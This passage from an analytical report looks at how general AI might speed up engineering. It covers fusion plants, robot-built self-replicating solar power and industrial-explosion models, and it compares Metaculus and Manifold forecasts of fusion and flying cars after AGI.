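On all four counts, AI should speed up the design of parts for a fusion plant or an aircraft well before it speeds up building and testing them. The surrogate models and tokamak controllers are some evidence of this, but they don't show how much sooner a finished machine will work.

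Measurements that follow AI's effects through to new products have a poor record. The best known came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), but its figures can't be used as evidence because MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data. The paper, by an MIT doctoral student, reported that an AI tool helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, which led to 17% more product innovation. The reported pattern resembles the one in software.

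A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, choosing recipes and analysing the products by itself. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and argued that none of the 41 was a new material. The robots had worked quickly, but the software seems to have misidentified what they made.

The lack of good measurements doesn't show that AI has failed to speed up physical engineering. Demirer and colleagues could compare developers' output week by week, but a reactor or a new aircraft takes years to finish. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so a five-year engineering project that started then won't finish until 2030.

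## Solar power built by robots: the case that bottlenecks can be bypassed

A reactor that takes years to build delays the energy supply only if people need that reactor. People who expect general AI to change the physical world quickly think it could often find a faster route to the same result, and that robots could end the shortage of builders. Their best worked example is about solar power, and if it is right, it matters more to fusion than any improvement to a tokamak.

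### From AI researchers to new machines

Ajeya Cotra, who researches and forecasts AI, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent new technologies far faster than people could, including more powerful successors to themselves. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". (Molecular nanotechnology would build objects molecule by molecule.) She also told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that there is a good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050.

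Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the claim about spacecraft and divides the reasoning behind it into two parts. The first is that AI systems would improve very quickly once they automated AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that a shortage of extremely capable workers is the main obstacle to such technologies, which few people have checked for any particular technology. The claim also depends on whether "develop" means producing a design or a working machine.

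*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, is more cautious. It argues that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it would build things like nanobots. It also says that the system's means of acting on the physical world will matter greatly, as will the law, but it leaves forecasts about robots to others.

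In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give a more detailed argument for a smaller claim. They start from the amount of research being done. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. They base this on several trends that multiply together. The computing power used to train the best models has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and better methods get more out of each unit of it.

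This hardly affects total research while AI does only a small share of it, but total research grows much faster once AI contributes as much as humans do. Suppose human and AI researchers each contribute one unit of effort, human effort grows by 4% a year, and AI effort grows 500 times as fast, or by 2,000%. A year later there are 1.04 units of human effort and 21 of AI effort, so the total has risen elevenfold, from 2 units to about 22. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

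They accept, though, that more research effort would speed up progress unevenly. They expect the most from mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less from fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Most of fusion's critical path is work of this slower kind. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay that takes up their argument, replies that a very intelligent AI would make the best possible use of scarce physical labour and fill the gaps with simulations. That would help, but the simulations would have to be checked against the real thing, as Kelly points out.

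MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that when technology accelerates, anything that doesn't becomes slower by comparison. If technology moved ten times faster, a two-year licence review would see as much technical progress as 20 years do now, and the design under review might well be obsolete before the regulator approved it.

### Robots that build robots

The fast view also needs a supply of physical labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe where it might come from in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

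They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. They guess that this would make workers about twice as productive, and that better management would make firms about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might also double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output roughly tenfold without better robots.

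This looks too high. The threefold figure comes from the gap between the average firm and the best firms, and part of that gap probably reflects better products or locations, which AI could not give to everyone. Good firms also tend to hire good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the advantage twice. The randomized trial of laboratory novices described earlier found no large benefit from chatbot advice, though those chatbots couldn't watch people work.

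Robots would eventually replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's machinery, plus AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

- American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). At that rate, the capital could reproduce its own value in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
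- A robot that works day and night, at twice the pace of an average worker on $40,000 a year, does $240,000 worth of work. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories would raise this to one or two years, and free AI labour would bring it back to about one.

Both methods give about a year, although the note's appendix ends by suggesting "a few years". By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

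Costs should also fall as production grows. Davidson and Hadshar think robot numbers would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in robot numbers, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. Twelve doublings, or about 4,000 times as many robots, would then take 5.6 years. But factories and machine tools also have to get cheaper, and Davidson and Hadshar note that whichever kind of equipment improves most slowly could hold back the rest.

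Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, gets a similar rate from much better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

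Robots matter more to this case than automated research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

But "fully" is a strong condition. In work by the economists Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that improve most slowly hold back total output, like the complementary inputs discussed earlier. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer to a shortage of labour, but it doesn't reduce how long the work takes.

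### A solar panel made to last one year

Binder found that energy would be the tightest bottleneck in an automated economy. In his model, with factories running at emergency levels, the economy doubles in about seven months. The doubling time rises to 17 months if the economy stops burning fossil fuels and relies on today's solar farms, because a solar farm takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself.

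In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, he therefore asks how quickly a solar power system could reproduce if engineers designed it solely to reproduce quickly. This is exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out whether and how people could build a technology that no one can build yet.

Binder's main idea is to give up durability. Much of an ordinary panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year will produce many times what it took to make it. His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, turn sunlight into electricity.

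A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel converts 25% of this, and Binder subtracts a fifth of that for dust, heat and other losses, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.08 megajoules, or about 0.1 megajoules for each watt it supplies. The rest of the system takes more energy to make, as the table shows for a version that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

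| Part | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Days of output needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 0.154 megajoules | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and the transmission line | 0.572 megajoules | 6.6 |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.174 megajoules | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 0.90 megajoules | 10.4 |

One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so it takes 10.4 days to pay back 0.90 megajoules. The transmission line accounts for about half the total. The payback time falls to 4.3 days with no line and rises to 28.4 days with a 3,000-kilometre line.

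The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste nearly half the energy that goes in, but iron ore costs almost nothing, and lithium batteries would take about ten times as much material. They hold roughly half a day's output. This is more than the four hours that a reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* called far too little, but it would not power a city through a cloudy week.

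### How quickly the system could copy itself

If the system spends all its power on making more of itself, it grows by 1/10.4, or about 9.6%, a day. Growth at that rate doubles it in 7.2 days. (The doubling time is the payback time multiplied by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.)

This leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. Aluminium for the transmission line comes from smelting pots, and each pot takes 2.6 terajoules to build. A pot makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which take 62 terajoules to produce, so it must run for about 16 days before its aluminium has taken as much energy to produce as the pot took to build. Over a normal working life, the pot would add a negligible amount to the energy needed per tonne of aluminium. In a system that doubles every two weeks, however, most pots are nearly new, so the energy used to build them is spread over far fewer tonnes.

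Binder estimates such a figure for 36 processes and adds them up. If *g* is the growth rate per day, *T* the payback time without factories and *K* the allowance for factories, then:

*g* × (*T* + *g* × *K*) = 1

*T* is 10.4 days. To get *K*, Binder multiplies each process's share of the 10.4 days by the time its equipment must run to use as much energy as it took to build. Aluminium contributes about 3 days × 16 days, or 46, and the total is 154. The equation gives a growth rate of 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Adding the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across his four designs, with and without storage and the long line, it ranges from 9 to 23 days.

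A delay ties up energy that the system could have used to grow. If everything waits *d* days before it produces power, multiply the left side of the equation by *e*^(*g* × *d*). The next table starts from the 13-day result and slows one input at a time. The waits apply to the whole system, which is cruder than Binder's own treatment of delays.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
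| Aluminium pots take ten times as much energy to build | 21 days |
| Everything waits 30 days | 24 days |
| Everything waits 90 days | 41 days |
| Everything waits a year | 100 days |

A one-year wait slows growth much more than a tenfold rise in the cost of an important factory. This supports Kelly's emphasis on calendar time, but even with the wait, the system doubles more than three times a year. Going from one gigawatt to the 18 terawatts the world now uses takes about 14 doublings. That is seven and a half months at 16 days per doubling, or just under four years at 100 days, plus a first year in which nothing new comes online.

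Binder also repeats the calculation with factories as heavy and expensive as today's, and the system still doubles in 32 days. This check matters because he used an AI model, Claude, to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories. Individual estimates could easily be wrong, but the average would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

### Missing steps, minerals and land

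Binder calculates the fastest growth that energy would allow, but other industries may not keep up. He expects mining and smelting to keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains. In his model, the present economy would take about five and a half months to double even with free energy. Solar power could grow faster for a while if other industries supplied it first, but it could hardly keep doubling every 16 days unless they became much faster too.

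The design also assumes that the technology works. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress, which he presumably expects AI to speed up. Panels with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them at scale. Researchers have shown that a key battery catalyst lasts for hundreds of hours, but the design requires it to last a year.

A general AI would probably find these problems much easier than the wall of a fusion reactor. A panel that only has to last a year needs only a year of testing outdoors, and researchers could test thousands of versions in the same field. To test reactor steel properly, they would first have to build a neutron source.

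Binder finds that known mineral reserves are enough for 18 terawatts, but that there isn't enough iodine or caesium for 100 terawatts. The speed of mining may be a more immediate problem. The perovskite layers for an 18-terawatt system need 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, which would take about 50 years to produce at the present rate of a little over 30,000 tonnes a year. Binder says seawater could supply more iodine at a higher cost, and that a panel without caesium should be possible. Either change would need new plants or new tests, which his doubling times don't include.

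The same system would need about 680,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Texas. That is less than half a percent of the world's land, so space isn't a physical limit at first. Getting permission to cover that much land with plastic film could be difficult, especially if operators have to replace the film every year. Replacement would use only about 3% of the system's energy output, but the waste could turn neighbours and governments against the project.

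The slowest permits would probably be for the transmission lines, since a 1,000-kilometre line crosses many people's property. An AI could avoid most of these permits by putting the factories beside the panels. Binder's version with storage and no line doubles in ten days. A single government with a large desert could approve the whole site in advance. He also expects governments to compete, since any country that refused the robots would see others get rich. China's caution about air taxis shows that design approval in a willing country doesn't guarantee quick use, but an accident in an empty desert would frighten fewer people than one over a city.

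None of this shows that anyone would choose to build such an economy. A forum post sharing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder praises the analysis but argues that it shows an industrial explosion is possible and gives very little evidence of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation and production bottlenecks among nine possible objections to growth about ten times faster than today's.

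### The state of robots in 2026

The argument relies on abundant robot labour, and in 2026 there is very little of it. Factories have millions of robotic arms, but conventional ones repeat preprogrammed movements. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in May 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. In August 2026, Binder described production of the kind of robot he has in mind as close to zero.

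The hardware is already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But today's robots can't replace workers like that. According to Binder, the new general-purpose systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much easier tasks than putting up a transmission tower in the wind.

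Binder thinks general AI would soon close this gap. An AI that can do every job a person can do remotely should also be able to operate a machine remotely, and people have done skilled work that way since the 1940s, when they began handling radioactive material with mechanical arms. This history is a good reason to think the mechanical parts are adequate, but it is weaker evidence that the control problem is easy, because the operators had a lifetime of experience using their own hands, and Moravec's paradox suggests that experience is hard to reproduce.

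His installation times can be used to estimate how many robots the solar installation would need. They come from tables of human working hours, such as 24 hours for each tonne of transmission tower and 8 for each tonne of battery. One terawatt, with its 1,000-kilometre lines, needs about 13 million tonnes of towers and 29 million tonnes of batteries. Installing these, along with the cables, converters and insulators, takes around 580 million hours. Finishing in 16 days would require about 1.5 million robots working without a break, not counting those in the factories or the machines that unroll the panels.

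At $30,000 each, those robots would cost $45 billion, which a few large companies could afford between them. Making them would be harder, because the factories don't exist and, as Binder notes, the machine tools to equip them are in short supply. He therefore expects a slow start. If general AI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise to tens of millions of units within a few years. The doubling times of a few weeks would come later, once robots are plentiful and engineers have the new panels working.

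### Why general AI might leave fusion for later

Even Binder's slow start would be hard for fusion to match. The United States generates about 490 gigawatts of electricity on average. Doubling that in four years with fusion would take more than 1,600 plants of 300 megawatts each.

Binder considered nuclear power for his fast-growing economy and rejected it. Fission plants are large and slow to build, and he expects fusion plants to be worse, besides being speculative. Suppose a fusion plant could repay the energy used to build it within 30 days of starting, but that energy had to be spent two and a half years before the start. By the equation for delays, fusion capacity could then double no faster than about every eight months, even if the plants worked perfectly and tritium were unlimited. A better reactor can't easily overcome the advantage of small units that start producing within weeks.

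If a general AI were asked for as much energy as possible within ten years, it would therefore probably recommend solar power. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *China is killing the US on energy*, Casey Handmer already argues that solar will supply much of the extra power AI needs over the next decade, though he runs Terraform Industries, whose business depends on cheap solar power. Solar needs no breakthrough to keep growing. Davidson and Hadshar list solar panels among the products that have at times doubled about every two years without help from general AI.

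Fusion would still have uses, but none of them is an urgent reason to build a fusion plant first. It could supply northern countries in winter, when half a day of storage is of little help, or places where people won't accept huge solar farms. It would also suit ships, and spacecraft far from the sun. If energy use grew several hundredfold, which would take less than five months at 16 days per doubling, there wouldn't be enough land even for Binder's panels.

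Fusion might then come after the robots, which would make it easier to build. Robots could assemble test machines, make superconducting tape and replace worn reactor walls, and cheap solar power could run the factories. Davidson and Hadshar say some technologies may not accelerate until an industrial explosion has begun, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments. Fusion needs such infrastructure. A steel sample would still need years of exposure to a neutron source, though robots might build the source much sooner.

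## What forecasters expect after general AI

A few dozen people have tried to estimate how soon fusion power would follow general AI (AGI) on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. In July 2024 the site opened *Five Years After AGI*, a series of 33 questions. Unless otherwise stated, forecasters must assume that AGI has not caused human extinction.

The fusion question is *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's energy?* (2024). In early 2025 the combined forecast of 35 people was 12%, and the middle half of them gave between 5% and 25%. By November 2025 the combined forecast was 20%, from 66 people. The November figures come from a list beside a related question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* A Dyson swarm is a vast number of satellites that surround a star and collect much of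 its light. The table adds other forecasts from the series, the latest from a list on Metaculus in October 2026.

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion supplies over 10% of the world's energy | 12% | 35 | Early 2025 |
| The same question, later | 20% | 66 | November 2025 |
| World energy use | 422,000 terawatt-hours a year | 28 | November 2025 |
| A spacecraft has overtaken Voyager 1 | 0.8% | 40 | November 2025 |
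| A Dyson swarm is under construction | 0.3% | 46 | November 2025 |
| Someone has uploaded a human mind to a computer | 4.5% | 85 | October 2026 |
| World economic growth | 7.4% a year | 35 | October 2026 |
| Share of the US population in work | 39.7% | 28 | October 2026 |

About 60% of American adults have jobs now, so these forecasters expect AGI to take over much human work. They expect much less change in the physical world. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is about one light-day from Earth, so a craft travelling near the speed of light would pass it within a day or two of launch. If AI built such craft as soon as Cotra expects it to develop them, 0.8% would be far too low.

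Catching Voyager within five years of AGI is very hard with slower rockets. If AGI arrived in late 2030 and a probe launched the same day, the probe would have to average about 190 kilometres per second, eleven times Voyager's speed.

### Which general AI the forecasters had in mind

The series page doesn't define AGI. Most forecasters may be using the definition from a separate and much more popular Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. *Manifold*, another forecasting site, reproduces part of that definition in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine. With suitable robot hands, it also has to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. The reference site Longterm Wiki lists two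 further conditions, high scores on a test of general knowledge and on a set of programming problems, and says that a system could meet all four and still not be able to replace human workers.

Unlike the cognitive definition used in this report, this one requires some physical ability, but not much, because one demonstration is enough and a model car is far easier to assemble than a tokamak. The five years could therefore begin when one laboratory has one capable robot and the world's factories have hardly any.

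Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier conditions. In October 2026, its forecasters' median dates were September 2027 for this weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one. Using the weaker definition for the fusion question would start the five-year period about three years earlier, when fusion companies would have built much less.

### What ten per cent would take

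Ten per cent of the world's energy is a great deal more than one working plant. The world uses roughly 180,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy a year, which means energy as people first obtain it, before power stations and engines waste part of it. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. A one-gigawatt plant that never stopped would produce 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, so it would take:

(10% × 180,000) / 8.76 ≈ 2,050 plants

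At the 422,000 terawatt-hours that forecasters expect five years after AGI, it would take about 4,800.

The number could be much lower, depending on how statisticians count. A coal plant turns only about two fifths of its fuel's energy into electricity, so some energy statistics multiply the output of nuclear, wind and solar plants by about 2.5 to show how much fuel they replace. A Metaculus question about nuclear energy's share resolved at 3.96% for fission and fusion combined in one recent year. That figure must include such a multiplier, because the world's fission reactors produce only about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.5% of 180,000 terawatt-hours.

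| How the statistics count fusion electricity | Plants needed at today's energy use | At 422,000 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| As electricity | 2,050 | 4,800 |
| As the fuel it replaces | 820 | 1,900 |

Even 820 fusion plants would produce more than twice as much electricity as all the world's fission reactors, although fission has been supplying grids for seventy years. To go from one plant to 820 in five years, fusion capacity would have to double every six months. If fusion plants had to supply the energy to build more of them, capacity would double every eight months, by the previous section's estimate, and there would be only about 180 plants after five years. Cheap solar power could remove that limit, and a rich economy could start building hundreds of plants at once.

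The tritium shortage would be harder to overcome. If each gigawatt of fusion power requires a starting stock of 3 kilograms, the smaller figure assumed earlier, a plant that sends one gigawatt of electricity to the grid needs about 7.5 kilograms. A civilian supply of 30 kilograms could therefore start four plants. Going from four plants to 820 takes 7.7 doublings, or more than eight years at a breeding ratio of 1.05 and about four years at 1.10. So fusion could reach 10% in time only if the first plants opened within about a year of AGI and bred fuel unusually well, or if engineers found another way to start new plants. They could run new plants on deuterium alone until the plants had bred some tritium, but this would be slow.

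Given this, a forecast of 20% looks too high. Readers can also infer very little from it about the first plant, because someone could be certain that a fusion plant will sell electricity within five years of AGI and still give fusion a 1% chance of supplying a tenth of the world's energy.

### Forecasts that don't assume general AI

Metaculus has older questions about smaller steps, and their forecasters don't have to assume anything about AI. The table takes the date of a first sizeable plant from *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* (2016) and the last row from *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* The others stood beside a question that Mati_Roy (2020) asked, *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?*

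| Milestone | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q of 5, counting energy that reaches the fuel | July 2037 | Not shown | 32 | Autumn 2025 |
| A 100-megawatt plant in service | November 2041 | 2034 to 2055 | 251 | June 2025 |
| Q of 1, counting all the electricity drawn | October 2043 | Not shown | 32 | Autumn 2025 |
| A private fusion company reports a yearly profit | October 2046 | 2036 to 2061 | 76 | Autumn 2025 |
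| Fusion supplies 0.1% of primary energy | July 2051 | 2040 to 2062 | 95 | Autumn 2025 |
| Fusion supplies 10% of primary energy | April 2080 | 2061 to after 2100 | 150 | Around the end of 2024 |

Six months earlier, in December 2024, Metaculus had put the 100-megawatt plant at December 2040, so the forecast slipped by eleven months. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, whose department promotes fusion, is more optimistic. As MishTalk's *Energy Secretary Expects Fusion to Power the World in 8-15 Years* reports, he told the BBC in 2025 that with AI's help people would know how to harness fusion within five years, and that it would be on the grid in eight to 15 years. That means roughly 2033 to 2040, mostly in the earlier half of the range that Metaculus's forecasters consider plausible.

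The median forecast for the 100-megawatt plant is almost two years earlier than the median for any machine releasing as much energy as it draws, which is odd because a useful power station would have to release more than it draws. The most likely reason is that 251 people forecast one event and 32 forecast the other, and few of them compared the two.

### Whether the two sets of forecasts fit

The forecasts with and without AGI don't strictly contradict each other. In February 2025, close to the time of the 12% forecast, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and gave a 75% chance of AGI by April 2038. If fusion has a 12% chance of passing 10% of world energy within five years, whenever AGI arrives, then the chance that both happen by April 2043 is at least:

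75% × 12% = 9%

The forecast without AGI gives a 25% chance by 2061, which leaves room for 9% by 2043.

The forecasts for later years are harder to explain. Suppose fusion has a 12% chance of passing the 10% mark in the first five years after AGI, and the same chance in each later five-year period if it hasn't already done so. The chance that it is still below 10% after *n* periods is 0.88ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 27 years. With AGI in 2030, the median would be 2057, not 2080. With the later forecasts of 20% for fusion and July 2032 for AGI (the date Metaculus gave in August 2025), the median would be early 2048. The chance would probably rise as the industry grows, which would make the median earlier still.

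Forecasters could defend both numbers if they think fusion will either grow very quickly after AGI or lose to solar power and never matter much. The forecast without AGI gives a 32% chance that fusion won't reach 10% this century. But it seems more likely that the people who chose 2080 hadn't thought much about AGI. On their dates, fusion grows a hundredfold between 2051 and 2080, doubling about every 4.3 years. Solar panels have at times doubled faster than that without general AI.

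The 12% also seems inconsistent with the forecast for a single plant. Interpolating between the dates in the December 2024 forecast gives only about a 30% chance of even one 100-megawatt plant by April 2035, five years after the median date for AGI. Together, the two forecasts imply that if a first plant exists by then, there is roughly a 40% chance that fusion already supplies a tenth of the world's energy. The comparison is rough because AGI might come later, leaving more time to develop fusion. Still, forecasters who doubted the first plant that much should probably have given far less than 12%.

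In April 2025, traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave a 56% chance in *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* that AGI would come before a reactor that produces enough energy to run itself. Metaculus's medians, by contrast, put AGI more than ten years before such a reactor. Manifold's *Will fusion provide >2% of US electrical power before 2050?* stood at 19%. That target is much easier to meet than supplying 10% of the world's energy, and the question allows 25 years.

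### Forecasts of flying cars

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of flying cars or air taxis that assumes AGI. The existing forecasts can therefore serve only as a baseline, and can't show whether people think AGI would help flying cars more than fusion.

The air taxi forecasts are pessimistic and come from very few people. In December 2024, 19 forecasters gave a 7% chance in Metaculus' *Will it be possible to order flying taxis in at least 5 cities before 2029?* (2024). In August 2026, 17 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that an FAA-certified eVTOL service would be open to the public in any American city before 2027. The delays that Joby and Archer announced about three months later suggest that the 17 were right to be doubtful. So was an earlier group of 258, who gave a 2% chance in Metaculus' *Flying cars (finally) arriving by 2021?*, since the cars didn't arrive. These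 results suggest that forecasters are sensibly skeptical of companies' announcements, but not that they could judge what AGI would change.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, made dated predictions about flying cars on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. He meant vehicles that both drive and fly. As Brooks (2026) repeats in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he expects:

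- no flying car that any US resident with enough money can buy before 2036;
- fewer than 0.01% of American cars to be flying cars before 2042, which is about 28,000 vehicles;
- fewer than 0.1% before 2050, or about 280,000, more than all the private and business aircraft in the country today.

Brooks says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that his forecasts have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. He thinks people go wrong because they assume that research, publicity, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. His record is less impressive than it sounds because many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, and these can fail only if the technology comes early. For example, his prediction that flying cars would go on sale no earlier than 2036 would be right even if nobody ever sold one.

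His forecasts don't assume AGI either. He also expects the dexterity of robots in use to stay "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Binder expects general AI to solve most of that problem soon after it arrives. If AGI comes in 2030, as Metaculus's forecasters expect, either he or Binder will be clearly wrong by 2036.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Few people took part in the fusion forecast, and they had little to gain from being right because the series has no prize money. Participation also varies widely between questions. For example, 168 people have forecast human extinction five years after AGI, but only 14 have forecast deaths from infectious disease. When a group is small, newcomers can easily move the result. In March 2026, 94 people gave a 35% chance of a universal basic income, according to a copy of the forecasts kept by Longterm Wiki. By July, Metaculus'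 *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* had 181 forecasters and the figure was 25%. The rise in the fusion forecast from 12% to 20% may likewise reflect who joined, because the number of forecasters almost doubled.

Metaculus plans to settle the fusion question on 1 January 2036, which may be too early. Five years will have passed since AGI by then only if AGI arrives before 2031, and in October 2026 the chance of that was only a little over one half. If AGI comes later, Metaculus will have to extend the question or leave it unanswered. Some forecasters may also have assumed that AGI would arrive before the closing date. If so, they were forecasting what follows an early AGI, when fusion companies have had less time to prepare.

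Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. If energy use grows by 2% a year until AGI arrives in 2032, it will reach about 207,000 terawatt-hours. To reach the forecast 422,000 five years later, it would have to grow by about 15% a year, twice as fast as the forecast for the economy. Energy use has usually grown more slowly than the economy. Data centres and robot factories could change that, but nobody explained the energy forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024), which had no comments as of November 2025.

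The lack of comments matters because the person who announced the series thought they were essential. In *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, he recommends simply accepting the combined forecast on short-term geopolitical questions, but he thinks readers should examine forecasters' reasoning on some long-term questions before giving their numbers much weight. He left Metaculus soon afterwards, which made his planned essay contest less likely.

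No panel of fusion or aviation experts seems to have been surveyed on what AGI would do for its field. AI experts have a mixed record even on AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 of them correctly predicted that AI would be writing high-school history essays by 2023. On one group of predictions, their only mistake was to be confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. But according to the article, a second survey, in 2022, made the experts look much less reliable. Even people who can predict what AI will do have no special knowledge of how long it takes to build fusion hardware, such as a reactor's vacuum vessel.

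### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI suggested another approach in July 2026, in the essay that examined Cotra's claim about spacecraft. Researchers would choose one technology and define it exactly. They would then state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they can control. From these, they would estimate how long the workers would take or what resources they would need. For example, researchers could assume that AIs can replace any remote worker and that each AI needs one H100, a common AI chip, to run.

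Metaculus's fusion question covers the first of these steps fairly well, but forecasters have to make their own assumptions about the AI. Two people might both answer 12% while one imagines a single laboratory system and the other imagines a billion tireless experts with robot bodies. Their average is hard to use because nobody can tell what would change it.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example of the whole procedure, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system. Exploratory engineering is the closest older tradition, but it usually leaves AI out. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for instance, took a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe, added a method for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonize every galaxy it could ever reach.

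The best argument for this kind of work is that it has sometimes succeeded. In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how fast a rocket can go:

Final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape Earth's gravity, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Exhaust from liquid hydrogen and oxygen can leave the engine at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh 13 times as much as the empty one. If gunpowder exhaust left at 2 kilometres per second, a generous estimate, the fuelled rocket would have to weigh 270 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuel might work and gunpowder wouldn't, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites at fixed points above the equator could relay signals around the world, about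 19 years before anyone did it reliably.

Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to make its point and that the failed attempts might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky's equation, one of the successes, showed that spaceflight was possible, but he could not have used it to work out whether it would take ten years or a hundred. Rockets and satellites also obey simple laws that people already knew. Fusion engineers don't yet know how a plasma heated mostly by its own fusion will behave, or how long steel will last beside it, so a calculation about fusion would have to include guesses about both.

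Some people object that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own. Epoch AI replies that researchers can start by considering a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build a technology within a few years, cleverer ones could too. If not, people would at least know which further abilities they disagree about. Epoch AI also thinks economic growth is a poor substitute for this analysis, partly because measured growth could fall even while machines took over everything. The 7.4% growth forecast is therefore weak evidence against rapid technical change.

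To illustrate the method for fusion, suppose that AGI arrives in November 2030 and that the technology being forecast is a 300-megawatt plant of a new design that sells electricity. Suppose also that AGI provides unlimited engineers but no better robots, so that the design takes almost no time, licensing takes a year and construction takes the five years assumed earlier for a first plant. The plant then opens in November 2036, a year after the five-year mark. If robots cut construction to three years, it opens in November 2034. Only the construction time differs between the two cases, not the AI's intelligence, so a forecaster could improve the estimate by finding out how fast robots could build a tokamak. Both dates assume that the new design works the first time.
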